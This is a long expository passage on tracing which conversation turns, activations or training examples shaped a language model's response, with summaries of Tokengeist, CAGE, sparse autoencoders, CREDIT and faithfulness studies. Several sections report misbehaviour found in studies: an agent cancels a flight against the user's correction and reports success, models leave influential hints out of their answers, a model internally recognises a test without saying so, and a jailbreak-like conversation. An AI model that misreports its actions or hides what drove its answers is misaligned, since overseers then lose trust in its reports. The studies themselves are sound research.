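One example is a conversation with an airline's customer-support agent. The user gives a user ID in turn 3. A chain of lookups starting from that ID leads to a tool result in turn 9 that includes a travel insurance field. In turn 23 the user gives a health reason for cancelling, and in turn 24 the agent combines this with the insurance field and decides that the user is eligible for a refund. After cancelling the booking, it writes in turn 28 that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund".

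A single pass over the transcript scored turn 27 highest and missed turns 3 and 23. Turn 27 only confirms the cancellation, so it can't be used to check the refund claim.

Tokengeist works backwards from the claim. It can use any method that scores parts of a context, including average attention, AT2 and ContextCite, and it repeats these steps:

1. Score every earlier sentence for its influence on the target text, and give each turn the score of its best sentence.
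2. Keep the three turns with the highest scores.
3. If one of them is a user turn or the system prompt, stop there.
4. If it is a tool result, link it to the assistant turn that called the tool and continue from that turn. This link needs no scoring, because the model did not write the result.
5. If it is an assistant turn, make the whole turn the new target and return to step 1, using only the text that came before it.

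The trace goes back at most eight links. Tokengeist then keeps only the links that score at least 85 per cent as high as the strongest link from the same turn. A fixed cut-off would work poorly because attention scores are small and their typical size varies from turn to turn. If two paths lead to the same turn, the turn appears once with two links, so the result is a graph rather than a chain. In the airline conversation, the trace goes through turn 24 and reaches the user's messages in turns 23 and 3.

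Step 5 has a weakness because it explains the whole of turn 24. If that turn had also mentioned the departure time, the source of the departure time could have taken one of the three places, even though the refund claim doesn't depend on it. Tang and colleagues leave finer tracing to future work, partly because the graphs would become large and hard to read. Tracing only the relevant span seems feasible, since the first step already explains a short span instead of a whole turn.

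### How well the traces match

To test Tokengeist, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, a set of 3,970 text spans from 685 conversations with tool-using agents. The conversations come from two existing collections, ConFETTI (tasks such as hotel bookings and banking) and TauBench (airline and retail support). Each span has a reference graph of the turns it depends on. The longest path in a graph averages 3.6 links on ConFETTI and 6.9 on TauBench, with a maximum of 17.

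Source recall is the percentage of original sources that a method finds. Edge F1 measures how well the method's links match those in the reference graph, and penalises missing and extra links. The table gives averages over four small open models. The middle column is a control in which the researchers added the fixed links from tool results to tool calls but did not trace any further.

| Measure and dataset | Scoring method | Single pass | Single pass with tool links | Tokengeist |
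|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source recall, ConFETTI | Average attention | 33.7 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
| Source recall, ConFETTI | AT2 | 39.1 | 56.0 | 92.5 |
| Source recall, TauBench | Average attention | 15.4 | 16.2 | 86.9 |
| Source recall, TauBench | AT2 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 86.2 |
| Edge F1, ConFETTI | Average attention | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| Edge F1, ConFETTI | AT2 | 40.2 | 58.5 | 72.4 |
| Edge F1, TauBench | Average attention | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 |
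| Edge F1, TauBench | AT2 | 18.1 | 28.7 | 54.5 |

On TauBench, Tokengeist raised the average source recall of the two methods from 18 to 87 per cent. Nearly all of this gain came from repeating the attribution, and the tool links added only about one percentage point. The tool links contributed more to edge F1, accounting for over half of the gain on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. Some of that contribution results from how the reference graphs were made, because the instructions for making them require the same link from every tool result to its call.

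Tokengeist's high recall partly reflects how many turns it returns. Its graphs on TauBench contain about 18 turns on average, in conversations that average 27. In another control, the researchers replaced attention with a simple measure of text similarity. Tokengeist's source recall on TauBench was still 76.5 per cent, but its edge F1 was only 14.7. Edge F1 is therefore the better guide to whether a trace is usable, and by that measure the best results on TauBench are moderate. Claims that combine several sources were the hardest to trace, with edge F1 averaging 52 per cent for Tokengeist and 23 per cent for a single pass of average attention.

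Scoring with ContextCite, which measures the effect of hiding sentences, gave a slightly lower edge F1 than average attention, at 65.8 on ConFETTI and 48.6 on TauBench. On one model, a TauBench trace took 70 seconds with ContextCite and about 1.2 seconds with attention.

Single-pass attribution might also miss sources because they are many turns back. To separate this from the effect of restatement, Tang and colleagues grouped the sources by distance and by number of links. On ConFETTI, a single pass of average attention found 65 per cent of the sources that were within four turns and one link away, but only 30 per cent of those at the same distance and two or three links away. Distance mattered about as much as the number of links, as the same method found 32 per cent of the sources that were one link away but at least ten turns back. Tokengeist found at least 90 per cent of the sources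 in each of these groups.

Traces can also help find the source of an error. In one conversation, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects this to the hotel only. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports success. The reference graph links that report to the original request rather than to the correction, which the agent ignored. On false statements of this kind, Tokengeist with average attention found the source of the error with an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.16 for a single pass. It was no better than a single pass at finding the text that would have corrected the error (0.28 against 0.30). A good attribution method shouldn't pick out that text, since text the agent ignored can't explain what it wrote.

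### Where the information came from, or what caused the response

Four OpenAI language models each generated a reference graph for every span, and the final version is usually one that at least two of them agreed on. Three of the researchers checked 100 graphs from the first model and accepted 95 as correct or nearly correct.

The models were instructed to include an earlier turn only if the later one would be wrong or incomplete without it. This criterion is causal, but the models applied it by reading the transcript, and nobody tested it by removing the turn and rerunning the agent. The benchmark therefore measures whether a trace matches a careful reader's account of where the information came from. For example, an agent that guessed the refund rule correctly would have the same reference graph as one that inferred it from the insurance field.

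The graphs also leave out the policy that a support agent usually has in its system prompt. The recorded conversations don't include this policy, so the instructions treat claims about policy as untraceable. If the airline's policy stated that insurance covers cancellations for health reasons, that rule would be one of the most important inputs to the refund claim, but the graph could not include it.

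Nearly all the long chains in MTCABench pass through tool calls, so the effect of depth cannot be separated from that of tools. Tang and colleagues therefore limit their claims to conversations with agents. An ordinary chat has no tool links to follow, and its restatements are often looser. A user might mention a bad knee, and three turns later the model might refer to "gentle routes". A booking number is much easier to trace because each restatement copies it exactly.

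GPT-4.1 generated the TauBench conversations, but it is a closed model, so the researchers measured attention in smaller open models that processed the finished transcripts. These measurements show how Llama or Qwen relates the parts of the text, but GPT-4.1 may have relied on different parts when it wrote it. RoPE-LIME's scores have the same limitation because they come from a smaller stand-in model.

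Tang and colleagues tested this by replaying conversations with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in the agent's role. They kept the user's messages and the tool results but had the model regenerate the assistant turns. Tokengeist still did much better than a single pass. With average attention on Llama's own conversations, edge F1 rose from 52.5 to 83.0 on ConFETTI and from 32.1 to 58.7 on TauBench. However, these cases are easier than the full benchmark. The models reproduced only about half of the original tool calls, and the spans that remained usable had shorter chains.

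The replay also showed that a finished transcript can be enough to recover the attention weights the model had when it generated its turns. For 36 turns that Llama had generated, weights recomputed with the same system prompt matched the originals almost exactly. Without that prompt, the three highest-ranked turns were the same in at most one case in twelve, so someone who has the right model but only the visible conversation could get a quite different trace.

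Even the correct attention weights do not show that a turn caused the response. A direct test would change the insurance field in turn 9 to "no" and have the agent continue from there. Changing the field and regenerating only turn 28 would probably make no difference, because turn 24 would still state that the user is eligible. Li and colleagues reran conversations in this way after replacing the model's replies, but such a test requires access to the agent and to working or simulated tools. A Tokengeist trace can reduce the work by suggesting which source to change and which later turns to regenerate.

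### Reasoning within a single response

Restatement also happens inside a response. A reasoning model may work out in its chain of thought that a route will be wet, then base its advice on that conclusion rather than directly on the forecast. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that many methods score the prompt's influence on each generated token and add up the scores, which omits any influence that passes through earlier generated text. Their method, CAGE, includes this indirect influence.

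CAGE starts with an existing attribution method and scores how much each generated token or sentence depends on everything before it, including the text generated so far. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose that the hiking conversation from earlier produced these invented scores:

| Text to explain | Rain forecast | Six-hour hike | Reasoning: "The ground will be wet" |
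|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: "The ground will be wet" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer: "Waterproof boots" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Looking only at direct influence on the answer, the length of the hike scores 0.2 and the forecast 0.1. CAGE passes the reasoning's 0.7 back to the reasoning's own sources. The forecast then gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and the hike 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. With A as the full table of scores, the same calculation for paths of any length is

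total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A² covers paths with one intermediate step, A³ those with two, and so on. Whereas Tokengeist keeps a few strong links, CAGE adds up all the paths.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on tasks that require several steps, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters. CAGE improved the attributions by up to 40 per cent on average, and by 134 per cent in the best case, compared with adding up direct scores. If the response is a single sentence and the method scores whole sentences, there is no intermediate text, so the two approaches give the same result.

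Because CAGE scales the prompt's scores for each generated token or sentence to add up to one, it cannot show that a response drew on what the model learned in training. If a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, CAGE would still divide all the credit for "Berlin" among parts of the prompt. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides input that counted against the response. Walker and Ewetz defend this choice by arguing that negative scores become unstable when multiplied along a path. They describe CAGE as a structured abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

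### Features inside the network

Tokengeist and CAGE can trace only the text a model has written. A model can also carry information forward in its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer for every token. A single number in one of these vectors often has no obvious meaning, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds each vector by combining a few directions from a large fixed set. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. A language model usually writes the description of each feature, based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

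An attribution graph connects the features. Each link is a gradient-based estimate of how much one feature contributed to a feature in a later layer or to the output. The graphs are hard to use on conversations because every token has its own set of active features. With 128 active features per token in each of four layers, a 250-token conversation can produce 128,000 nodes.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the activations over each turn and trains a sparse autoencoder on the averages. If the 250 tokens form ten turns, the graph has about 5,000 nodes. Averaging removes much of the detail about individual words but keeps properties that persist throughout the turn. In one test, the model incorrectly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for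 incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, while ordinary features picked up only digits and numerical reasoning.

The link from feature A in one turn to feature B in a later layer has the weight

weight(A → B) = activation of A × average over A's turn of (d · gₜ)

Here d is the direction of feature A, and gₜ is the gradient of B's average activation with respect to the network's state at token t. The weight estimates the effect of a small change, so it has the same limitations as other gradient scores.

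Der and colleagues tested whether the graphs could identify the relevant part of a system prompt. They used a prompt with 12 paragraphs and asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph, then compared each paragraph's share of the attribution with its share when the user made a neutral request. The intended paragraph's share rose for all eight questions, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. When the user asked for 347 multiplied by 28, the share of the paragraph about maths problems rose from 6.2 to 7.0 per cent, still less than the 8.3 per cent that an equal split would give it. The paragraph with the assistant's name had 20.2 per cent even for the neutral request. A developer who looked only for the largest share would therefore probably pick the wrong paragraph, so the comparison with a neutral request is necessary. Ordinary features showed increases of about the same size.

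They also used a graph to study a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused the user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive, meaningless text. Starting from this text, they followed the strongest links back to a feature for attempts to get around safety rules, and from there to features in earlier turns. When they did the same with ordinary features, the links led to concepts with no sensible connection to the outcome. The turn-averaged account is plausible, but the researchers chose the conversation and assembled the final graph by hand. People can also easily find a coherent story among more than a thousand nodes with readable labels.

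Their more systematic tests are less favourable to turn-averaged features. In 300 conversations, they increased one feature at a time and measured the effect on the features it was linked to. The link weights predicted these effects reasonably well, but less well for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones, and less well in longer conversations. Turn-averaged features gave the most readable picture of a conversation but accounted for the smallest part of the model's computation. A hybrid autoencoder, trained on both single tokens and turn averages, accounted for the most.

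Researchers may not need a separate autoencoder. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most of a network's own neurons are understandable without one. If he is right, attribution graphs could link neurons directly and avoid the errors that an autoencoder introduces.

### Translating activations into text

A newer kind of tool describes activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into a written description and another to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Although the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithful or readable descriptions, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus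 4.6 before its release, they helped reveal cases where the model internally represented the conversation as a test without mentioning this in its text.

Such a description can show what information is present at some point in the network, but not which turn it came from. To find out, a researcher would still have to change the turn and see whether the description changes. The outputs can also be noisy, as with the Jacobian lens, a related tool that reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved its results largely by discarding poor readouts.

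In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how networks work. The team now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which also leaves methods like Tokengeist and CAGE with less text to follow. Another is the growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour, where a central question is often what in the context caused it. The team has put much work into such investigations, including some of recent cybersecurity incidents. Lindsey writes that as models put less of their reasoning into words, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

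## Asking the model which inputs it used

The simplest way to find out which inputs a response relied on is to ask the model. This takes one more message, works on closed models that return only text, and gives an answer that anyone can read. A user who was told to wear waterproof boots can ask why, and the model will probably mention the forecast.

That explanation is itself a generated response. It may mention the forecast because the forecast led to the advice, or only because rain is the obvious reason to wear waterproof boots, which anyone reading the transcript would also guess. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to be real introspection.

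Asking for reasons can also change the answer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a version of the model Tulu followed a user's suggestion on 79 per cent of arithmetic questions when it answered directly, but on only 19 per cent when it reasoned first. The written reasoning therefore can't explain the direct answers, since many of those answers would have been different if the model had reasoned first.

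### Comparing the claim with a rerun

A researcher can check a model's claim about an input by removing the input, rerunning the model and seeing whether the answer changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test self-attribution. The researchers asked short factual questions and added a source that pointed to a particular answer X, such as a user who writes "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." In each prompt, they told the model to end with a line that starts "RELIED ON:" and names the information its answer depended on, or "none".

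They then asked the same question four times without the source. They counted the source as influential if the model gave X with the source and in at most one of the four reruns. They counted it as non-influential if the model didn't give X with the source, or gave X in at least three of the reruns. They left out the cases in between.

A model can make two kinds of error. An omission is a failure to name an influential source, and a false attribution is a claim to have relied on a non-influential one. The overall score is

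balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential sources named + share of non-influential sources not named)

A model that names the source every time gets 1 for the first share and 0 for the second, which averages 0.50. A model that always writes "none" gets 0 and 1, so it also scores 0.50. A model that names sources at random, say 30 per cent of the time, gets 0.3 and 0.7, which gives the same average. Plain accuracy would be misleading because most suggestions are non-influential, so a model could score well by never naming a source.

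This is leave-one-out with a yes-or-no result, so if two sources both suggest X, the test can label each of them non-influential. The test also uses only four reruns. Suppose a model gives X half the time on its own and always gives it after the suggestion. The suggestion matters, but the test would label it influential in 31 per cent of cases and non-influential in another 31 per cent. The labels are most reliable when the model almost always or almost never gives X on its own.

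Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions with user suggestions, and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of the models named an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 10 per cent. GPT-5 mini named 71 per cent of the influential suggestions but also 65 per cent of the non-influential ones, so its statements were almost useless for identifying which suggestions had influenced it.

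Whether a model names an input that influenced its answer also depends on where that input came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro named an influential answer key in its system prompt in 92 per cent of cases, though there were only 40 such cases. It named influential user suggestions in 8 per cent of cases.

### Training on counterfactual answers

The reruns can also provide training data. CREDIT, the training method that Zhou and colleagues propose, has four steps:

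1. The model answers questions that come with a source, and ends each answer with its "RELIED ON" line.
2. Four reruns without the source show whether it was influential.
3. A program rewrites only that last line. If the source was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise the new line says "none".
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the corrected responses, with at most two non-influential examples for each influential one.

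No one has to label anything, and the model's reasoning and answers remain unchanged. The training data covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The table gives results for user suggestions on 105 test questions.

| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | None, but the prompt explains the test | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
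| Qwen3-8B | Same format, shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.80 | 19% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | CREDIT | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.60 | 66% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | CREDIT | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 0.62 | 56% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | CREDIT | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

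The shuffled-label control shows that the gain comes from the counterfactual labels, not from practice at writing the line. The gain for Qwen3-14B is borderline on so few questions, but it held up on a new set of 500 questions.

These scores are less impressive than they look. A simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, without consulting any model, scores between 0.76 and 0.89. It does well because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But the rule only tells users whether the answer matches their suggestion, which they can already see, and not whether the model would have given that answer anyway.

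The more informative test therefore uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule scores 0.50 by construction. On the set of 500 questions, CREDIT raised balanced accuracy on these answers from 0.51 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.63 to 0.81 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.58 to 0.70 for the Qwen-based DeepSeek model. The statements thus give the user new information, though they are still often wrong.

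After training, Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses. The researchers read 50 omissions and found that in 32 the model presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge. Of 50 false attributions, 48 named information that the model hadn't needed. Both errors were more common when the model's own knowledge was uncertain, which suggests that it may be estimating how likely it was to know the answer. That would be useful, but it differs from observing what happened inside the network, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model introspects.

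### Sources that the training left out

If a model has learned to report what its answer depends on, it should also do so for kinds of source not used in training. The table gives balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B on the 105 test questions.

| Source | Part of CREDIT's training? | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
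| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata | No | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User who claims expertise | No | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting tool outputs. It had learned to write either "your suggested answer" or "none", and in the validation data it wrote "none" for 63 of 75 influential tool outputs. Training on four kinds of source improved its reporting of two kinds that were not in training, metadata and claimed expertise, but not of a third, system-prompt notes. The gains shrank to 0.04 for metadata and 0.08 for claimed expertise when the researchers reworded the sources.

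The skill also transferred to longer passages from an existing benchmark that argue for a wrong answer. Balanced accuracy on these rose from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84. When a prompt contained two sources that supported different answers, it rose from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. However, when the influential source was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models named it in only 8 to 9 per cent of cases.

All of this concerns questions with one short answer. Applying the method to a long chat would require rerunning the model for every turn and finding a way to compare open-ended replies.

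### Does written reasoning mention the hint?

The reasoning a model writes before it answers may show which inputs it used without anyone having to ask. Zhou and colleagues compared CREDIT with an existing method that trains a model to mention influential suggestions in its reasoning. With the existing method, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer. The model could write in its reasoning that a suggestion was shaping its answer, then leave the suggestion out of the answer it gave the user.

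Untrained models often do the same. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint on a multiple-choice question. Young searched each text for words related to the hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
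| Neither | 11.8% |

The models differed widely. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 94.7 per cent of Step-3.5-Flash's cases, compared with 19.6 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained such a word.

Keyword searches are a crude measure because words such as "pattern" or "evaluation" can appear for other reasons. Young also counted cases where the answer matched the hint's wrong option, and a model might have given some of those answers without the hint.

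A model can also mention a hint without attributing its answer to it. Keyword matching found that the reasoning mentioned one hint, a professor's opinion, in about 97 per cent of cases. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used nearly the same cases, but there Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged this hint's influence in only 53.9 per cent. For hints that appealed to consistency with a prior answer, the rate was 35.5 per cent, which is worrying for dialogue because a model's earlier replies often shape its later ones.

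With Sonnet as the judge, rates across the 12 models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, but a different judge would have given different figures. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. Two of the classifiers differed by 30.6 percentage points on Qwen3.5-27B. It is therefore safe to claim that one model discloses more than another only when the same classifier scored both, and even then another classifier can rank them differently.

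How information reaches the model also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them clues to a user's preferences, then asking for help with a related question. In one scenario, the question was how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue was either a plain summary of the user's politics or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. For answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

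In every model, this happened less often when the same text came from a tool rather than the user, and when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by chance, since each question had two sides and the answers took the user's side only 43 to 58 per cent of the time overall. When a clue had no effect on an answer, there was no influence to disclose. Still, a gap in all 15 models is a good reason to distrust reasoning as a record of what an agent took from its tools.

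### Omission or incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every unmentioned hint as a sign of false reasoning. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so an explanation may be incomplete without being wrong. In their tests on three small models, the usual method marked at least 80 per cent of explanations as unfaithful. But when they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60 per cent of cases for one model. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it even though it didn't mention the hint.

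They also sampled many explanations for each question. For a hint from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90 per cent in one model and below 50 per cent in the other two. For hints in metadata or in visual marks, sampling more explanations hardly raised that chance.

Their distinction is fair, but it is little help to someone who wants to know which inputs shaped a response. That person usually reads one explanation, which is inadequate for this purpose if it omits the decisive input. Reasoning can also contain steps that the answer didn't depend on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes maths problems where the written steps include an error but the final answer is correct, because the model corrected the error without writing down the correction.

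### Making answers and explanations agree

Another way to check an explanation is to compute attribution scores for it. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) scored each word of a question twice, once for its effect on the model's answer and once for its effect on the explanation that followed. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. They call a high correlation self-consistency.

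The study covered more than 85,000 answers by two Llama models to multiple-choice questions, with five explanations for each answer. In one example, a model correctly chose "windy" as the condition for sailing, and "sails" was among the words that mattered most. Its most consistent explanation drew on the same words and described how wind fills the sails, while the least consistent one discussed calm seas instead.

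The correlations were generally low. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the Llama model with eight billion parameters averaged 0.18 when LIME computed the scores. Admoni and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of explanations, marking the most consistent of the five as preferred and the least consistent as rejected. This raised the average to 0.21, and the average for the worst explanation in each set of five from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy hardly changed. Training only on the best explanations lowered the average to 0.11.

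Agreement of this kind does not make an explanation true. Self-consistency was about the same for right and wrong answers, but that is not a problem in itself, because a model can explain a mistake faithfully. A more serious problem is that the scores measure which words the explanation depended on, not what it claims. An explanation could depend heavily on the word "rain" and still describe the boots as a matter of style.

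The result also depends on the attribution method. Models trained to be consistent according to LIME showed little improvement according to integrated gradients, and vice versa. When the two methods ranked the same five explanations, they ranked the same one first about 20 per cent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 per cent. Two random rankings of five items would give the same figures on average, although Admoni and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement. Because the two methods often rank different explanations as the most consistent, training on one method may mostly improve the model's score on that method.

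*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) avoids this dependence by rewarding a model when its explanation mentions a factor if, and only if, changing that factor changed the decision. Like CREDIT, it uses the model's behaviour as the standard rather than a second set of estimated scores.

### What self-reports are good for

An explanation can miss some influences and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, and explain why. A second model then predicts the first one's judgement of a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

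gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, they recover 6 of the 20 missing percentage points, which is a gain of 30 per cent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain was between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

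Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were worse than none, leading all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, contrary to the principle it had cited.

These were yes-or-no decisions about short profiles and dilemmas, so the results may not carry over to chat. But they support using self-reports to choose which inputs to test first. If a model names two turns out of 40 as its reasons, a developer can delete those two and rerun the conversation, which takes far less computation than scoring every turn. This catches false attributions but not omissions, the more common error in most of the frontier models Zhou and colleagues tested. Finding omissions requires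 deleting turns the model did not name.

### Looking for introspection inside the network

A correct self-report doesn't show that the model has inspected itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly reports its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. A different model can infer the temperature equally well from the same text. A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer doesn't have. The better predictions from models' own explanations are some evidence for such access, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews such studies and concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but not reliable in general.

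In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for signs of introspection in a model's internal computation. They distinguish a faithful report, which is accurate, from a grounded one, which arises from the process it describes, so a lucky guess can be faithful without being grounded.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as choosing between washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had random hidden preferences over five attributes, so the model could not guess them from common sense. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute, a question they had never trained it to answer.

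After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). By step 3,000, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Learning to act on its preferences had also taught the model to describe them accurately.

To see what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues added small sets of new weights to both versions and trained each set on one new character. They used integrated gradients to score how much each part of these weights contributed to choices and to reports. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for 32 faithful models and 0.08 for 32 unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, choices and reports apparently relied more on the same weights. The researchers checked this by switching on only the most important weights for one task and then testing the model on the other. The faithful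 models needed 8 to 12 times fewer weight matrices to recover the same share of the effect.

This suggests that researchers could assess a group of self-reports without reading them. But the faithful models were all built on the later version and the unfaithful ones on the earlier version, so the difference in similarity could partly reflect other effects of longer training. The two groups also overlapped, and an accurate report with low similarity might be a correct guess.

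A further experiment avoids the first of these problems by comparing the 100 original characters within the earlier version. The model reported some characters' preferences much more accurately than others'. The characters with more accurate reports tended to have higher internal similarity, but the correlation was only 0.197 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375). Internal similarity therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy between characters, far too little for a user to judge from it which of the model's reports to believe.

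## Estimating which training examples shaped a response

Some responses have no source in the conversation. If a chatbot says that it volunteers at an animal shelter, and no shelter appears in the user's messages or the system prompt, the idea must come from something the model learned in training. Training data attribution is the attempt to find the examples responsible, which may mean searching thousands of conversations or billions of passages.

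### A matching sentence

The shelter remark comes from a real chatbot, an English tutor that Shi, Zeng and Lee (2020) built for the messaging app WeChat and described in *The Design and Implementation of Language Learning Chatbot with XAI*. The tutor used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on conversations between people playing invented characters. In a test chat it wrote "I'm a volunteer of the animal shelter", and the researchers looked for an explanation in the fine-tuning data.

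They searched for the most similar passage with TF-IDF, a score from search engines that gives more weight to rare words:

score of a word in a passage = times it appears there × log(number of passages / number of passages that contain it)

"Animal shelter" is a rare phrase, so the researchers used it to find a passage that contains it. Software then reduced the passage to triples of subject, verb and object, and the researchers added by hand the triples it had missed. They then paired the tutor's sentences with the triples. The remark about the shelter matched "I volunteer at animal shelter", "I like to ride horses" matched "I taking care of horse", and "That is awesome" matched a triple with the same words.

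These pairs show resemblance, which is weak evidence of influence. "That is awesome" probably appears in many conversations and in GPT-2's pre-training text. Shi and colleagues did not search that text because they assumed it had supplied only grammar. The shelter passage is a better candidate, but the model might have written the same remark without it. A similarity search returns a closest passage for every response, whether or not that passage had any effect. To test for an effect, the researchers would have had to remove the passage and retrain the tutor, which they did not do.

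Influential examples may also look nothing like the response. A conversation about fishing could teach a model to bring up its own hobbies, but a search for a phrase from the response, such as "animal shelter", would not find that conversation.

### What would change without the example

The usual definition of influence is therefore a comparison between two training runs. For a training example z and a response r,

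influence of z = log P(r | model trained on everything) − log P(r | model trained without z)

This applies leave-one-out to the training set instead of the conversation. It requires a full training run for every example. Two runs on the same data can also produce slightly different models, and that random difference may be larger than the effect of removing one example.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They were developed in statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains the mathematics, which is based on a simple description of training.

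Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples, where the loss of a text is its negative log-probability. The gradient of an example, g, now means the slopes of its loss with respect to the model's parameters, not its input. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. At the minimum, the gradients of all the training examples cancel out.
2. Removing z takes away its gradient, so the remaining examples pull the parameters to a new minimum.
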